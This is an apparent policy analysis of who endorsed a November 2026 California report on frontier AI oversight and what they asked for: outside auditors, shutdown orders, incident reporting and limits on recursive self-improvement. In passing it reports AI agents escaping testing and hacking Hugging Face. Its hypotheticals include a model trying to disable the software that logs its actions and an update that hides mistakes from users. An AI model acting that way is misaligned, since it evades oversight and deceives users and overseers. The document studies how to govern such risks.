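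Fathom mainly stands to gain influence. Compulsory verification would make its idea part of how California regulates the industry, and other states might copy it. A group that carries out audits could gain more directly.

### AVERI

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes and conducts third-party audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. In this case, the governor's office told readers the organization's goal, describing it as a nonprofit working to make auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

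*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's test of Google's Gemini model, in which the auditor and the developer each had information to keep from the other. If Google saw the test questions in advance, it could train Gemini to answer them well, and the test would no longer be fair. Google would not give its model's weights to outsiders.

They solved this with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its owner cannot read. Both parties first approved the code that would run there. The hardware then proved cryptographically that it was running only that code, a step called attestation. AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted weights entered the enclave only after that, and the model produced its answers there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

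AVERI gave Google a confidential report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements, and published no safety score for Gemini. The arrangement protected both sides' secrets, but the public learned little about the result. A law requiring audits would have to specify how much of each audit the auditor must disclose, at least to the state.

AVERI has also developed a framework that sorts audits into four levels by how much assurance they provide. If California made verification compulsory, the Government Operations Agency would need criteria for judging audits, and AVERI's framework would be an obvious candidate. AVERI could also apply to become an IVO, although it does not say in its comment that it will. Although it is a nonprofit, it could gain fees, donations and a larger role.

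AVERI's experience also makes its opinion more useful, because an organization that has negotiated access to a frontier model knows where a company is likely to resist and which tests are feasible. Few organizations have this experience, and most of them would benefit from the mandate, so legislators will often have to get technical advice on auditing from people who hope to see more audits.

### Jason Wolfe and OpenAI

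The governor's office gave no title or employer for Wolfe. He is almost certainly the Jason Wolfe who works at OpenAI. His quotation links to the X account w01fe. A user with the same unusual username on the code-sharing site GitHub belongs to the organization plumatic, which publishes software from the defunct news startup Prismatic. According to The Org's *Jason Wolfe*, OpenAI's Wolfe led engineering teams at Prismatic and joined OpenAI's technical staff in March 2023. He earned his doctorate at UC Berkeley.

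Wolfe works on OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) reported in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* how well the models follow it. They used 596 test prompts covering 225 points in the document. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe cautioned against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they had not weighted the prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise in real use.

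OpenAI wrote the rules for this exercise, chose the questions and supplied the grader. It also went beyond what the law requires by publishing the test suite so that outsiders could study and criticize it. The IVOs in the November report would go further by checking a company's safety evaluations from inside the company. Wolfe was therefore supporting outside scrutiny of work close to his own.

Wolfe was also supporting tougher rules for his employer, OpenAI. Johnson names it as one of the companies the emergency shutdown authority could apply to, and the state's attorney general had sued it two days before Wolfe posted. Support for a rule usually deserves extra weight when it comes from someone the rule might hurt, and the governor's office lost that advantage by not saying where Wolfe works. It may have left this out because he wrote that he "personally" supported the ideas.

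Even so, Wolfe's post was a smaller departure from OpenAI's position than it might seem. In August, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By November, an OpenAI employee could favor stricter rules in general without contradicting the company. Wolfe may have gone further than OpenAI on particular recommendations, but readers cannot tell from his quotation which ones he supported. He endorsed "many of the ideas" in the report, including all those that someone called Sneha had mentioned, but the governor's office printed neither Sneha's surname nor the post he was referring to.

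### Bullock and Shooster

Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), has written about how laws should define a frontier model and about federal efforts to preempt state AI rules. LawAI was not one of SB 53's three sponsors. Like any group of specialist lawyers, it might gain some influence if California adopted a complicated new law, but Bullock has no stake comparable to Freedman's or AVERI's.

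Bullock also wrote the most discerning of the comments, and a legislator who wanted a quick outside opinion would learn the most from it. He praised the report highly, identified questions it had left to the legislature, and warned that much of the value of its incident reporting proposal would depend on how a bill was worded.

Shooster, the executive director of Citizen Safe AI, gave the most extravagant praise. He wrote that Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" by getting the recommendations into law. The governor's office put his quote first but did not explain what Citizen Safe AI does or where it works. He may be Jay Shooster, a consumer protection lawyer who ran for the Florida House as a Democrat in 2024 and lost.

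The claim makes more sense to someone who thinks that AI could soon cause a catastrophe and that California has a real chance of preventing it, though it sounds absurd to someone who sees the report as ordinary state regulation. Many people in AI safety circles believed that week that AI could soon cause a catastrophe. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that fears of an approaching catastrophe were higher than ever, following reports that AI was greatly speeding up AI development at Anthropic and, less alarmingly, at OpenAI. Some people predicted recursive self-improvement as early as the following summer.

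Hashim and colleagues wrote that some people in the AI safety community had given up on policy altogether, and they considered this premature. For anyone close to giving up, a large state proposing shutdown powers and limits on recursive self-improvement was very good news. This probably explains some of the warmth in the endorsement statement. Shooster's sentence is therefore better evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is than of whether the recommendations are well designed.

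### The governor-elect

Becerra's support matters most in practice, because he will be governor when the legislature takes up most of these proposals. Newsom's term ends on January 4, 2027, and Becerra will sign or veto bills that legislators pass after that date. He promised to "move quickly with the Legislature".

Becerra represented Los Angeles in Congress for 24 years before becoming California's attorney general in 2017 and President Biden's health secretary in 2021. As attorney general, he oversaw the first regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, so he has experience turning a broad technology statute into detailed rules. He also sued the first Trump administration more than 100 times, which is relevant because California may have to defend its AI laws against federal preemption.

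If the legislature creates an emergency shutdown authority, his administration will probably be the first to hold it, and he will take much of the blame if officials use it badly or fail to use it in time. He therefore has an institutional reason to care about the details as well as the general idea. He also had a political reason to call the report a "starting point" that he would build on, because it let him support Newsom's work while leaving room for a law of his own.

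### How far "across the country" holds up

The entries from Shooster to Woodside contain six individuals and one organization. By type, they break down as follows.

| Type | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Elected officials | 1 | Becerra |
| AI policy, safety or auditing groups and their staff | 5 | Shooster, Bullock, AVERI, Freedman, Woodside |
| Company employees speaking for themselves | 1 | Wolfe |
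| Companies | 0 | None |

The governor's office connects Becerra with California through his title but gives no city or state for the other six. Wolfe probably works in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Freedman made his earlier career in Colorado, and Shooster may come from Florida. "Across the country" is probably true if it means only that some of the seven live outside California, but the office offered no evidence for it.

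The seven people quoted do not show the broader support that most readers would take the phrase to mean, such as support from other states' governments or from a range of industries and professions. The only elected official among them is about to govern California, and none of them speaks for a company. Quoting an official from Connecticut or Virginia, which also have laws on independent verification, would have supported the claim more than quoting another AI policy specialist from anywhere.

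"Leaders" is also a generous term for some of the people quoted. It fits Becerra and, reasonably well, the founders and directors of organizations. But Wolfe's listed title is member of technical staff, which OpenAI gives to many of its researchers and engineers.

A more accurate headline would have been "AI safety specialists welcome the report." The endorsements have some value because most of the seven people quoted could read a technical policy document in a few hours and comment on it knowledgeably. But five of the seven work for groups that deal with AI safety, law or auditing, and two of those groups sponsored bills that the report builds on. Their agreement is weaker evidence of broad support than the same number of endorsements from sources such as a hospital association, a police chief and a chamber of commerce.

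Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) nevertheless opens by repeating the claim of national support as news, and credits it to Newsom. The article's timestamp is thirteen seconds earlier than the one on the governor's page, so it was probably a rapid rewrite with no independent reporting. It names all of the seven except Wolfe and adds nobody else. It also takes Bullock's joke about a ban on recursive self-improvement literally, and tells readers that the report includes such a ban.

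## What the supporters praised and what more they asked for

The seven supporters liked different parts of the November report. In the statement from the governor's office, five of them cited independent verification, more than cited any other recommendation. Shooster named no feature, and Wolfe pointed to someone else's list instead of giving his own. The table shows the clearest mentions of six recommendations.

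| Recommendation | Clearest mentions |
|---|---|
| Independent verification | Bullock (the IVO section is "very good"); AVERI; Freedman; Becerra; Woodside, who specified embedded evaluators |
| Minimum standards | AVERI; Becerra ("robust standards"); Woodside |
| Emergency shutdown authority | Bullock; Becerra ("real shutdown authority"); Woodside, who wrote of emergency orders |
| Incident reporting | Bullock; Becerra ("full incident reporting") |
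| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Bullock, who welcomed a ban; AVERI, which wants monitoring |
| Which companies the law covers | AVERI; Woodside |

It is unclear whether Freedman was asking for minimum standards. He asked governments to "set meaningful guardrails", which could mean technical standards, a shutdown power or many other measures.

The list of new measures at the top of the governor's November 18 press release put emergency shutdown authority first and left out incident reporting and scope. A kill switch is easy to explain to the public. Specialists have good reason to care more about verification, because officials need someone who has examined a developer's systems to tell them whether a shutdown mechanism works or an incident report is complete. But the count also depends on whom the governor's office chose to quote. Freedman and AVERI both promote outside auditing as their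 work. Without them, verification and shutdown would have the same three supporters: Bullock, Becerra and Woodside.

Bullock, AVERI, Freedman and Becerra did not mention the recommendations on whistleblowers and CalCompute, even though an employee or contractor may notice a problem long before an auditor does.

### What they meant by independent verification

AVERI especially liked the combination of government safety and security standards with outside checks on whether companies comply. Freedman wants IVOs to "measure and address risk", which is broader than checking compliance.

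Suppose California required every frontier model to refuse at least 99 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon. An IVO tests a model that refuses 99.6 percent of them, so the model passes. During the tests, the model tries to turn off the software that records its actions, but the standard doesn't cover that behavior. An IVO that only verifies compliance has no more to do. One with Freedman's broader job could treat the behavior as a risk and press the developer to deal with it.

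The broader job would catch problems that nobody foresaw when writing the standard. It would also give private organizations a lot of discretion over what a developer may do, and developers would reasonably want a way to appeal. SB 813 is closer to Freedman's view, since an IVO would choose its own methods of assessing risk. AVERI's comment does not rule that out, but the two descriptions could lead to quite different bills.

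Freedman also took the report to endorse IVOs as "the way to mitigate catastrophic risk". That is a little too strong, because the Government Operations Agency also recommended standards, shutdown orders and limits on RSI, which officials would have to impose themselves. Freedman seems to accept this, since later in the same comment he asks for the use of "traditional government powers".

Becerra's position is the least clear. He wrote that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". An outside firm that read a developer's documents once a year and the permanent evaluators on Woodside's list would both fit that description, but they differ enormously in cost and usefulness.

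His remark about pinky promises is also a criticism of SB 53, which relies on frontier developers to design their own risk management, as Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers explain. The criticism is slightly unfair, because the attorney general can penalize a large developer for breaking its published framework, though the state has few ways to detect a violation.

Becerra had been much more cautious during the campaign. On September 18, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety, including two requirements Newsom called for that day. Two months later, after winning the election, Becerra promised to put four measures into law, but he left largely open how strict each one would be.

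### Bullock's change of mind about the kill switch

Bullock had expected the shutdown proposal to be "kind of silly / not useful". He had some reason to, since Kay (2026) had reported in September, in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, that a kill switch might not be technically feasible.

After reading the report, Bullock wrote that the agency had "some very useful things" to say about how emergency shutdown authorities should work. Because reading the proposal changed his mind, his praise is better evidence of its quality than praise from an expert who had wanted it for years. But he began with low expectations and did not explain which parts had persuaded him.

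Bullock praised the design of the legal power. Even a good statute cannot make a company's shutdown procedure work, and nothing in his comment suggests that he had changed his mind about the engineering.

By "real" shutdown authority, Becerra probably meant that the state, and not only the company, could give the order.

### Incident reports and the wording of a bill

Bullock agreed most with the report's section on incident reporting, which he called "very close to what I would've recommended." He added that a lot would depend on the details of the legislative text.

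One such detail is the meaning of "discover", because discovery starts the recommended 48-hour clock. Suppose monitoring software flags a strange connection to an outside server on Monday. An engineer looks at the alert on Wednesday and suspects that an AI agent has escaped its test environment. The security team confirms it on Friday. The report to the state is due on Wednesday if the alert counts as discovery, on Friday if the engineer's suspicion counts, and on Sunday if discovery requires confirmation.

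Starting the clock at the earliest of these would send the state too many false alarms, since monitoring software raises many alerts, while starting it at the latest would reward a company for investigating slowly. A bill could start the clock when an employee has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred, which in this case would probably be Wednesday.

Becerra promised "full" incident reporting. He may have meant reports of more kinds of incident, more detailed reports, or both. The governor's office counted dozens of escapes in 2026, and for escapes like these, covering more kinds of incident matters more than adding detail.

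### Monitoring RSI or limiting it

Bullock and AVERI both welcomed the recommendations on RSI. Bullock wrote "I'm here for it" about what he jokingly called a ban. AVERI agreed that monitoring steps toward RSI should be "the first priority of the IVO ecosystem" and did not mention a limit.

Monitoring could mean checking what share of the changes to a developer's training code a model makes without human review. If that share rose quickly, an IVO could warn the state. Someone would then have to decide whether to intervene, and without the power to impose a cap, officials might be able to do little more than express concern. AVERI may well support a cap too, but its comment isn't evidence of that. Bullock is therefore the clearest supporter of the limits on "the most alarming forms of AI development" that the governor's office claimed its leaders backed.

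AVERI did not say why it put RSI first. The reason is probably the one Hashim and colleagues described that week, that RSI might speed up progress dramatically and take it out of human control. Developers have some time to respond to most other failures, but with RSI the next model could be considerably more capable before anyone had finished examining the last one.

California will have few IVOs at first, so prioritizing RSI also means delaying other evaluations. An evaluator who spends a month working out how much research a developer has handed to its models cannot spend that month testing shutdown procedures or the security of model weights. AVERI did not say which of these should wait.

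Becerra left RSI out of his list. A limit on automated research would be the most intrusive of the recommendations for companies that employ many people in his state, and he would have to defend it in office. He may also have wanted a short list. He promised to "calibrate further where the evidence says we need to", which leaves room to add a limit later without committing him to one.

### Which developers the law should cover

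Woodside's list includes "fixing scoping in existing state laws", and AVERI backed one such fix, using "significant investment in AI R&D" as an alternative to the revenue test.

The idea had come up in California before. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises legislators on the cost of proposed laws, analyzed a ballot initiative that would have created an independent AI safety commission. The initiative would have covered companies that do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain scale thresholds.

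Unlike the initiative's definition, AVERI's version refers to investment without saying where the research takes place. Under the initiative, a developer might have escaped the commission by moving its researchers to Nevada. A test based on total investment would remove that incentive, but it would also cover companies with hardly any presence in California, some of which would argue in court that the state has no authority to regulate them. Legislators could reduce that problem by applying the law to any company that either does research in the state or offers its models there, though the law would still not cover a laboratory that did neither.

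The bill would also have to define "significant" with a number, which AVERI did not suggest. A low figure would cover companies that spend heavily on AI but train no frontier models, such as carmakers working on self-driving vehicles, unless the bill kept SB 53's computing threshold. A high figure would miss the well-funded laboratories with little revenue that the change is supposed to cover.

### Requests for speed

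The most common request was to move quickly. Wolfe wrote that "urgent action is needed", and Freedman called the report a "starting gun". According to Newsroom America's summary, Woodside called on Newsom and the legislature to act now. AVERI made the most specific request, asking the governor either to call a special session or to use his existing authority. Counting Becerra, who promised to move quickly, five of the seven supporters favored quick action, the same number that cited independent verification.

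Only the governor can call a special session in California, and legislators may then pass laws only on the subjects he names. The main advantage is that laws can take effect sooner. Most laws from a regular session take effect on the following January 1 at the earliest, while a law from a special session normally takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. A bill passed on March 1, 2027, would normally take effect on May 31 if it passed in a special session that ended that day, but on January 1, 2028, if it passed in the regular session.

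Legislators can make a law take effect immediately in either kind of session by declaring it urgent, but that takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Newsom has said he would prefer a special session too. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Becerra was more likely to call it, since a new legislature takes office on December 7.

AVERI's alternative, acting under existing authority, would be faster but weaker. A governor can tell state agencies to prepare, move up their deadlines and change the state's requirements for its vendors, but he cannot use an executive order to make a private developer give an evaluator access or obey a shutdown order that no law authorizes. Newsom said on December 1 that he planned another executive order to help agencies prepare for the new laws. That is the kind of action AVERI suggested, though it falls well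 short of what AVERI wants.

Some recommendations would benefit much more from speed than others. The Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports, so a wider definition of an incident and a 48-hour deadline could apply as soon as the law took effect. The state could also begin collecting figures on automated research fairly soon. Compulsory verification has to wait until California has qualified IVOs. A special session in January could therefore pass the reporting rules first and leave the harder parts of verification to the regular session without much delay.

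### Questions they left open

Bullock was the only specialist who gave a real warning about drafting and did not call for speed. His two concerns conflict with the others' requests, because a rushed legislature has less time to decide what "discover" means or who should choose a developer's auditor.

But he did not seem worried that the agency had left the legislature to decide who pays and selects the IVOs, and called this "an encouraging sign". His reaction is surprising because the gap is important, but it fits his other work. LawAI has built its 2026 program around "radical optionality", meaning policies that preserve flexibility while AI's future is uncertain, and Bullock wrote an essay about it with the institute's director, Christoph Winter. Someone with that view might prefer that an agency describe the choice honestly rather than commit to an answer after two months of study.

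The argument against leaving the choice open is that evaluators currently work on behalf of the companies they audit, as Johnson reported. If legislators can't agree on a new arrangement, a bill that only makes verification compulsory would keep this one, and developers would have good reason to encourage the disagreement. Leaving the choice open is therefore safer if the bill also sets a default, such as having the state assign evaluators, that applies until the legislature chooses something else.

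Freedman expected disagreements over "logistics, timing, and costs". The direct cost of verification should be modest for a large developer. Ten embedded evaluators at $400,000 a year each would cost $4 million, or 0.2 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $2 billion a year. Delay would cause more conflict. If evaluators could hold up a release for several weeks, a company might lose far more in sales than it paid for the evaluation, and would press for strict deadlines on the IVO's work.

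Freedman also expected a debate about the powers of the states and the federal government. He didn't take a side, and asked both to make IVOs compulsory. The two requests would be easy to reconcile if Congress set a minimum and let states go further. If Congress set weaker rules and barred states from adding to them, he would get a federal law but lose California's stronger one. He said that "the time for navel-gazing is over" and that none of these disputes should delay action.

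### First, but not yet the strongest

Becerra described California's law as the first but not yet the strongest, which undercuts the governor's office's claim that the state's framework is "nation-leading". AVERI implied the same when it wrote that the state had "the opportunity" to turn the recommendations into the country's strongest safety laws.

The office could defend its wording by citing the range of AI subjects California regulates. Its press release listed state laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud, cybersecurity and workers, as well as frontier models. But a state can regulate more AI subjects than any other and still have weaker rules on the most dangerous models. Becerra did not name a stronger law, but New York's RAISE Act is stricter on at least one point, because it gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 generally gives them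 15 days.

"Celebrate" fairly describes the tone of several comments. Bullock called the report "excellent", and Freedman thought it "the best a report like this can be". Shooster's praise was the warmest, but it was conditional. Newsom would earn his place in history only "if he's able to get these recommendations across the finish line", and he had less than seven weeks left in office when Shooster wrote that. Becerra expects California's law to begin catching up in January and plans to sign the legislation himself.

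## Companies, advocates and other states outside the statement

The governor's office quoted no representative of a frontier developer, although frontier developers would have to admit the evaluators, file the incident reports and obey any shutdown order. Anthropic and OpenAI had each sent Newsom recommendations in October, while his panel was still working, and Anthropic has also commented on the finished report. Anthropic supports some of the report's main ideas and has asked for more on at least one point, but doubts the value of laws built around a kill switch.

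### Anthropic's October letter

Anthropic wrote to Newsom on October 15, and the letter became public twelve days later. According to Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the company said the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds that it poses a "serious risk".

In *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a process that would begin with independent evaluators, who would send the state attorney general their findings about a model's dangers. An attorney general who concluded that the model might soon cause a catastrophe could then go to court for an order against it. That order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it.

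Anthropic also wanted outside safety auditors to work inside leading AI companies, and wanted large developers to publish risk reports at least every six months. Companies would pay the auditors through a state-run fund rather than directly. This went further than the November report, which left the legislature to decide how auditors would be paid. The fund would protect the auditors' independence only if someone other than the developer chose them.

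Anthropic agreed that every leading AI company should be able to shut its models down quickly. But it warned that requiring kill switches for entire models could give officials a "false sense of reassurance". It preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer.

The warning is fair, because an off switch is useful only if somebody knows there is a reason to use it. A developer could pass a test of its switch every month while failing to notice that one of its agents had been breaking into other companies' systems since the summer. The Government Operations Agency's proposal meets part of this concern, because it describes several layers of intervention and also recommends evaluators who might notice the agent. Anthropic and the agency differ more over who should be able to order a shutdown.

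### A court order or a shutdown order

*California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reports that under the agency's plan, officials could shut a system down if the danger was imminent and the developer was unable or unwilling to contain it. A court would presumably get involved only if the company challenged the order. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would need a judge's agreement before it could stop anything.

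| | Anthropic's proposal | The November report |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | An evaluator's report to the attorney general | An emergency that the developer has not contained |
| Degree of danger | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Imminent danger |
| Who gives the order | A judge | The state |
| What the order can stop | Release, internal use or further work | A dangerous system |

The two powers suit different problems. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and the developer plans to release the model in June. A judge would have weeks to hear both sides. A shutdown order would fit this case poorly, because the danger is serious but nothing has gone wrong yet, and the company could argue that the threat is not imminent.

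If a group of AI agents started disabling hospital computers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and the developer insisted that its logs showed nothing unusual, waiting until Monday for a hearing could lead to deaths.

Courts can move faster than that when the law provides for it. In domestic violence cases, a California police officer can telephone an on-call judge at any hour and get an emergency protective order that lasts up to a week. A judge can also issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm, but must normally hold a hearing within 15 days. An on-call judge for AI emergencies is therefore possible. Expertise is the harder problem, because a judge who can assess an officer's account of a violent partner in a few minutes would struggle at 2 a.m. to decide whether the attorney general or the developer was reading the server logs correctly.

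California could use both emergency orders and the courts. An official could order a shutdown that would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The attorney general would use the slower court process for models that looked dangerous before release. This would limit the damage from a mistaken or political order while still letting the state act in the first hours of an emergency without waiting for a hearing.

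The court process has another advantage for openly released models, whose weights nobody can recall. Anthropic's proposal would let a court block publication, whereas an emergency power designed for systems already causing trouble might be used too late.

Anthropic has its own reasons to want a judge involved. Rozen reports that in June the Trump administration cited national security in ordering the company to immediately restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and that the Commerce Department later lifted the order. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would dislike a company if an official could shut off its main product overnight. But its proposal is strict in a way few companies volunteer for, since a court could halt internal research on a model that had never harmed anyone.

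### Cuéllar's comment on the report

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told Johnson of CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the finished report move the conversation forward on issues such as the independent evaluation of AI models.

Anthropic's comment is cautious support. A company can welcome a report for advancing a conversation and still oppose the bill that follows. Independent evaluation was also a safe thing to praise, since Anthropic had asked for it a month earlier. Anthropic is among those who welcomed the report and whom the governor's office did not quote, but its comment does not endorse the whole report.

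Cuéllar became involved in California's AI policy before he joined Anthropic. In September 2024, when he was president of the Carnegie Endowment, Governor Newsom named him to the group that produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report lists him among its contributors, all of whom wrote in an independent capacity. It did not mention a kill switch, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*.

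When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li joined in a statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) published the statement with its announcement of the signing. Scott Singer and Ian Klaus, who worked on the 2025 report, later wrote the Carnegie study of SB 53 with Cuéllar and Ziosi.

The agency built on ideas Cuéllar had helped to develop, though he was not on the panel that advised it in 2026 and so was not praising his own work. His comment may seem less trustworthy because he is a former adviser to the governor who now speaks for a company the governor proposes to regulate, and such moves make people worry about industry influence. But he favored outside checks on AI companies before Anthropic employed him, so his job does not explain that opinion, though it could still affect his views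 on the details.

Anthropic also has a commercial relationship with the state. In June, Claude became the first AI productivity tool available to every state agency, as well as to cities and counties, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026). If those agencies come to rely on Claude, an order to shut it down would interrupt the state's own work, so officials might hesitate to give one even in a real emergency. This is a practical argument for the narrower interventions that Anthropic favors, and for making sure that agencies have a backup.

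### The pause of November 30

Twelve days after the report came out, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). He did not mention California's plan in that explanation. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, because Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September and the recommendations were not yet binding.

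A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to win its customers, and it can resume whenever the pressure becomes too great. Mandatory standards would reduce that pressure by applying to the competitors too. This weakens an argument opponents could make, that California doesn't need the rules because the pause proves companies will stop voluntarily when they see danger.

During a pause on general release, a developer could also keep training its next model, use it for research and perhaps offer it to a few selected customers. Outsiders currently have few ways to know how much of this goes on. The embedded evaluators in the November report could tell the state whether a developer had slowed its work or had only delayed its announcements.

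### OpenAI before and after the report

OpenAI's known views all predate the report. In August, the company asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI had just described its agents' breach of Hugging Face as a "warning shot" for itself and the world, in an article that Newsweek quotes.

OpenAI sent its recommendations to Newsom on October 20. Stanciuc, relying on Politico, says the company backed shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models. It may have argued against court orders or just not mentioned them. Either way, it had already accepted two of the report's more intrusive ideas in some form. But shutdown controls can be operated by the company itself, so the letter is not evidence that OpenAI would accept an order from the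 state.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Whether or not this argument helps OpenAI in court, it favors rules that apply to the whole industry, because one developer losing a lawsuit will not solve a problem that they all share.

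### Companies and trade groups with no known response

News searches turn up no statement on the November report by OpenAI, Google or Meta. They also turn up none by the technology industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress or by the California Chamber of Commerce, all of which would normally take an interest. Jason Wolfe's post is not an OpenAI statement, since he spoke only for himself.

These organizations cannot safely be counted as opponents, because a company's position on an old bill is a poor guide to its position on a new proposal. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047 in 2024, but OpenAI later reversed its position on SB 53, and views on AI safety changed a great deal in 2026.

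Companies and trade groups may also have had ordinary reasons to say nothing. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from the state. A trade group usually needs a position its members can share, which is easier to find when there is a bill to read. The November report left important choices open, so a company might support one version and oppose another.

Better evidence should be available once the legislature considers a bill. California's committee analyses list the organizations that have registered support or opposition, and many also send letters explaining why. These records would show whether a company objects to outside verification in general or only to a particular feature, such as the state choosing the verifier.

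### Advocates who wanted similar rules

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, supported several of the same measures without commenting on the report. Tess Vartanian, a legal fellow there, told Rubio-Licht in a discussion of the suit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face incident "shows why lawsuits are not enough". She called for rules on how developers test frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, and outside audits and assessments.

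Her reasoning explains what new legislation would add to the attorney general's existing powers. Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceptive business practices under California's unfair competition law and of creating a public nuisance by infringing on the public's right to a safe and secure internet. Vartanian described both claims as "novel, untested legal arguments". Plaintiffs have usually brought nuisance claims over products such as guns and opioids.

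With the recommended rules in force, the state could bring a much simpler case. It might need to prove only that a developer discovered an escape on Monday and did not report it by Wednesday, and it would not have to persuade a judge that an escaped agent is a nuisance. The state could also act sooner. Bonta sued in mid-November, four months after the July breach, when any damage to Hugging Face was long since done. A lawsuit can punish negligence and deter other companies, but only after somebody has found out what happened.

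In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI might have violated SB 53. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and the group said the company had not done so for its latest Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

This is an allegation, not a finding, but it illustrates a strength and a weakness of the current law. SB 53 requires developers to publish their promises, so an outside group can notice when a document is missing. However, it cannot tell whether a published document is accurate. Compulsory verification is meant to fill that gap.

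The complaint also suggests that new duties will accomplish little if the state doesn't enforce them. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. Johnson's list of the recommendations does not include a higher cap. A developer that expected a delayed release to cost it $50 million could rationally break the rule and pay the penalty, unless the state could also take away something more valuable, such as permission to release the model.

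### Illinois and Massachusetts

Other states were considering their own AI rules before Newsom released his. By September, state legislators had introduced more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, up 24 percent from the year before, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026). Two of these bills deal with subjects close to the November report's.

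The Illinois bill would require developers to follow their own safety frameworks and have a third party assess their compliance every year. A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further and require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI supported a narrower version.

The differences would affect whether and when an outside evaluator catches a problem. Suppose a developer updates a model on March 1 and the new version hides mistakes from its users. An assessor following the Illinois approach might report in December that the company had done everything in its framework, which could be true even if the framework doesn't cover hidden mistakes. An evaluator in Massachusetts would test the model by July at the latest. The embedded evaluator that California is considering could see the problem in March, before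 the developer released the update. California's recommendations would therefore provide the closest scrutiny of the three, but only if the legislature keeps evaluators in place continuously. If it requires only periodic audits, Massachusetts might have the stricter rule.

Neither bill is a response to the November report or shows what officials in those states think of it. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker promoted his state's bill on September 18, the same day Newsom signed his executive order. Pritzker mocked the president for saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Curi describes both governors as contenders for the presidency in 2028, which gives Pritzker a political reason to promote his own plan, whatever he thinks of California's.

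Governors competing to lead on AI safety have an incentive to pass strong laws, but also to make them different from their rivals' laws. If each state insisted on its own auditors, a developer might have to give three teams access to its most sensitive systems, and each additional team would give spies another way to get at the model's weights. States could avoid most of this by accepting each other's evaluations, so that a report from a California IVO would also satisfy Illinois and Massachusetts.

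### Costs and open models

Ten embedded evaluators might cost $4 million a year. This is a small burden for the richest developers, but it would be 13 percent of revenue for a laboratory that earned $30 million. The recommended change would expand the definition of a large developer to include such companies.

Nick Maduros, head of the Government Operations Agency, answered the general worry about regulation by calling safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). That is more a slogan than an argument. A better reply is that spending measures a laboratory's ability to pay more accurately than revenue does. If investors can provide $2 billion for chips and researchers, they can provide another $4 million for someone to check the results. This argument fails for a university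 or a small nonprofit, so the threshold for "significant investment" needs to be high enough to exclude them.

Open models raise a more difficult problem. In 2024, critics of SB 1047, including Hugging Face, complained of its "technically infeasible requirements", according to eWeek. A developer that has published its weights cannot promise to shut down every copy. If the law required that promise, no one could legally release a powerful open model in California, whether or not the model was dangerous.

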